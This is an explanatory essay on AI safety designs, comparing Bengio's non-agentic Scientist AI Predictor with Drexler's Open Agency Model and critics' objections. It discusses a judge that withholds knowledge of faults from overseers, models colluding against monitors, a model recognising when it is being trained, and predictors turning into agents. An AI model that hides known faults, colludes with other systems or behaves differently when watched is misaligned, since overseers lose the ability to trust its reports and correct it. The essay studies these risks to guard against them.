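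A separate argument about accuracy is that, with enough computation, the share of queries on which the Predictor is overconfident approaches zero. Overconfident here means, for example, being more than 95% sure of something that the ideal would consider less than 90% likely. But this result rests on an assumption that the Predictor converges on the ideal for nearly all queries, and it doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular query. As with a calibrated judge of code, the remaining errors could be concentrated in an unusual kind of patch.

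The Predictor may also know things that it can't put into words. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio accepts that the system may withhold knowledge but argues that it won't lie. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows internally.) But if a judge fails to report a fault and overseers approve the work, the result is the same as if it had lied. The design is safe in this respect only if the missing knowledge shows up as uncertainty, so that the system gives a middling score or no answer.

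### What exists so far

The Scientist AI is mostly a theoretical proposal. The 2026 paper reports no experiments, and it lists requirements for separating claims from facts but gives no algorithm for doing so. LawZero's research page lists no trained Predictor. It does describe an experiment in which researchers targeted a sentence and altered the internal activations of existing models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The models could identify the targeted sentence, often with perfect accuracy. One of the alterations resembles dropout, a technique used in training, so a model might be able to recognize when it is being trained. The experiment helps researchers understand that risk, but it doesn't test the Predictor.

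There are thus no figures for how well the Predictor would judge patches, proofs or research, and getting them could be expensive. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio as saying that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. Bengio hopes a demonstration will persuade governments, donors or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, reports that critics worry the Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter. Bengio argued in the same interview that the Predictor can become the basis of a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, but the theorem does not cover that extension.

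### Dividing the roles

Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model*, also wants to avoid a single system that both plans and acts, but would do so by dividing the work between systems. Several models propose plans, and others compare and criticize them to help people choose. Separate agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with fixed budgets and deadlines, while other models monitor the results. To fix a software bug, five models might each write a patch, others might look for faults in the patches, and a program that can't edit the code might merge the one a person picks.

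This arrangement limits what each system can do with a bad goal. A model that proposes a plan doesn't carry it out, and people discard most proposals. Plans also have to be clear enough for other systems to follow, so people can often read them too, and can reject any that are poorly explained.

The systems in Drexler's open agency have limited roles but not necessarily limited abilities. He stresses that "division of labor does not imply division of competence" and that very capable models could fill every role, so a judge could be a frontier reasoning model. Bengio and colleagues try to build a judge without goals, whereas Drexler expects alignment to be imperfect and tries to make the failures less harmful.

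Readers of the proposal worried that even if each part of the system mostly does what people want, the parts may compete for larger budgets, which could pull the system away from its purpose. Another reader, who favors the idea, estimated that having many models check one another would take 10 to 20 times as much hardware. Drexler's essay offers arguments but no experiments.

### Does the danger gather in one part?

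Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, objected to Drexler's related idea of splitting advanced AI into services. Soares expects that either the parts will be too weak to do the work that matters, or one of them will become so capable that it poses the whole alignment problem by itself. Designing a new kind of drug, for instance, requires someone or something to understand biology that nobody understands yet. If the model that proposes the design has this understanding, a weaker evaluator may not see what the design would do, and if the evaluator has it too, overseers have to worry about both systems.

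One reply is that Soares has misread Drexler's argument, which requires only that the parts be unable to collude, not that they be weak. Collusion among highly capable systems may be fragile under conditions that are easy to set up. If a proposer hides a flaw, one of the evaluators may still report it. This reply answers the worry about deliberate conspiracy better than the worry about blind spots that the evaluators share.

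The designer of a similar architecture accepts that one part will hold most of the capability, and would control it by checking its engineering designs against a formal specification and a model of the world. Much then depends on the specification, as with a proof in Lean. A critic in the same discussion thought the hard problem was instead building a system that gains understanding people lack and doesn't kill them. The critic suspected that AI would gain this understanding while building the model of the world, before any checking began. The designer expected that stage mostly to organize known science, and described the whole approach as a compromise for when time is short, not a permanent solution.

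The Scientist AI falls clearly on one side of Soares's dilemma, because nearly all its knowledge is in the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues accept that capability is concentrated there but deny that this must make the Predictor dangerous. Whether they are right depends on whether a system that only predicts can be an agent.

### When a predictor acts like an agent

The published criticisms mostly address a 2025 version of the proposal, which contrasted a chess program that prefers winning with a classifier that has no goal. Raymond D points out that one could train a classifier to rate chess moves. Playing the moves it rates highest would make it a chess player without changing anything inside it. A judge used for best-of-N selection similarly acts through its scores, which determine which output people use. A model that predicts agents well also has to understand how they deceive and collude,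 and might apply that knowledge to itself.

A defender of the approach replied that powerful agents are worrying because training selects their outputs to cause certain results, even when people try to prevent those results. A predictor's answers depend on what is true, whatever people do with them. In the chess case, if someone deliberately played the lowest-rated moves, an honest classifier would keep giving the same ratings, but a system with the goal of winning would reverse them. The 2026 paper similarly allows the complete system to be an agent, provided that its goals are in code people can inspect and the Predictor doesn't adjust its answers to bring about an outcome.

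The same defender described agency as a matter of degree. At one extreme, developers train a system on a company's stock price over several years of decisions. At the other, they score each output directly, regardless of what it causes. The second kind of training could still produce an agent by accident, but this seems much less likely. Another participant noted that if agency is useful, a less agentic method may need more computation to reach the same ability, and the extra computation might bring some agency back. No one in the discussion knew the net effect.

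Raymond D also raised a problem specific to work people can't check. Several models of the world may fit all the data but imply different answers to the questions nobody can settle, and a sufficiently capable predictor could choose among them without anyone noticing. The Bayesian ideal would average over the models, so the worry applies to the trained approximation. Overseers would have to detect that it was choosing rather than averaging, on questions where they have no answers to compare with its own.

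*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* criticizes an earlier result from Bengio's group, a limit on the probability of harm that holds only if one of the system's candidate theories describes the world correctly. The paper argues that verifying this condition for open-ended use is nearly the same as solving the safety problem. The 2026 theorem doesn't need the condition, because it measures danger against the Bayesian ideal rather than the real world. But the argument that the Predictor will be accurate still depends on the condition.

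The critique adds that no theorem about training can guarantee that nobody will connect a predictor to a program that acts on its answers. The 2026 design assumes there will be such programs and requires people to audit their rules. Whether the audits happen depends on the organization that runs the system.
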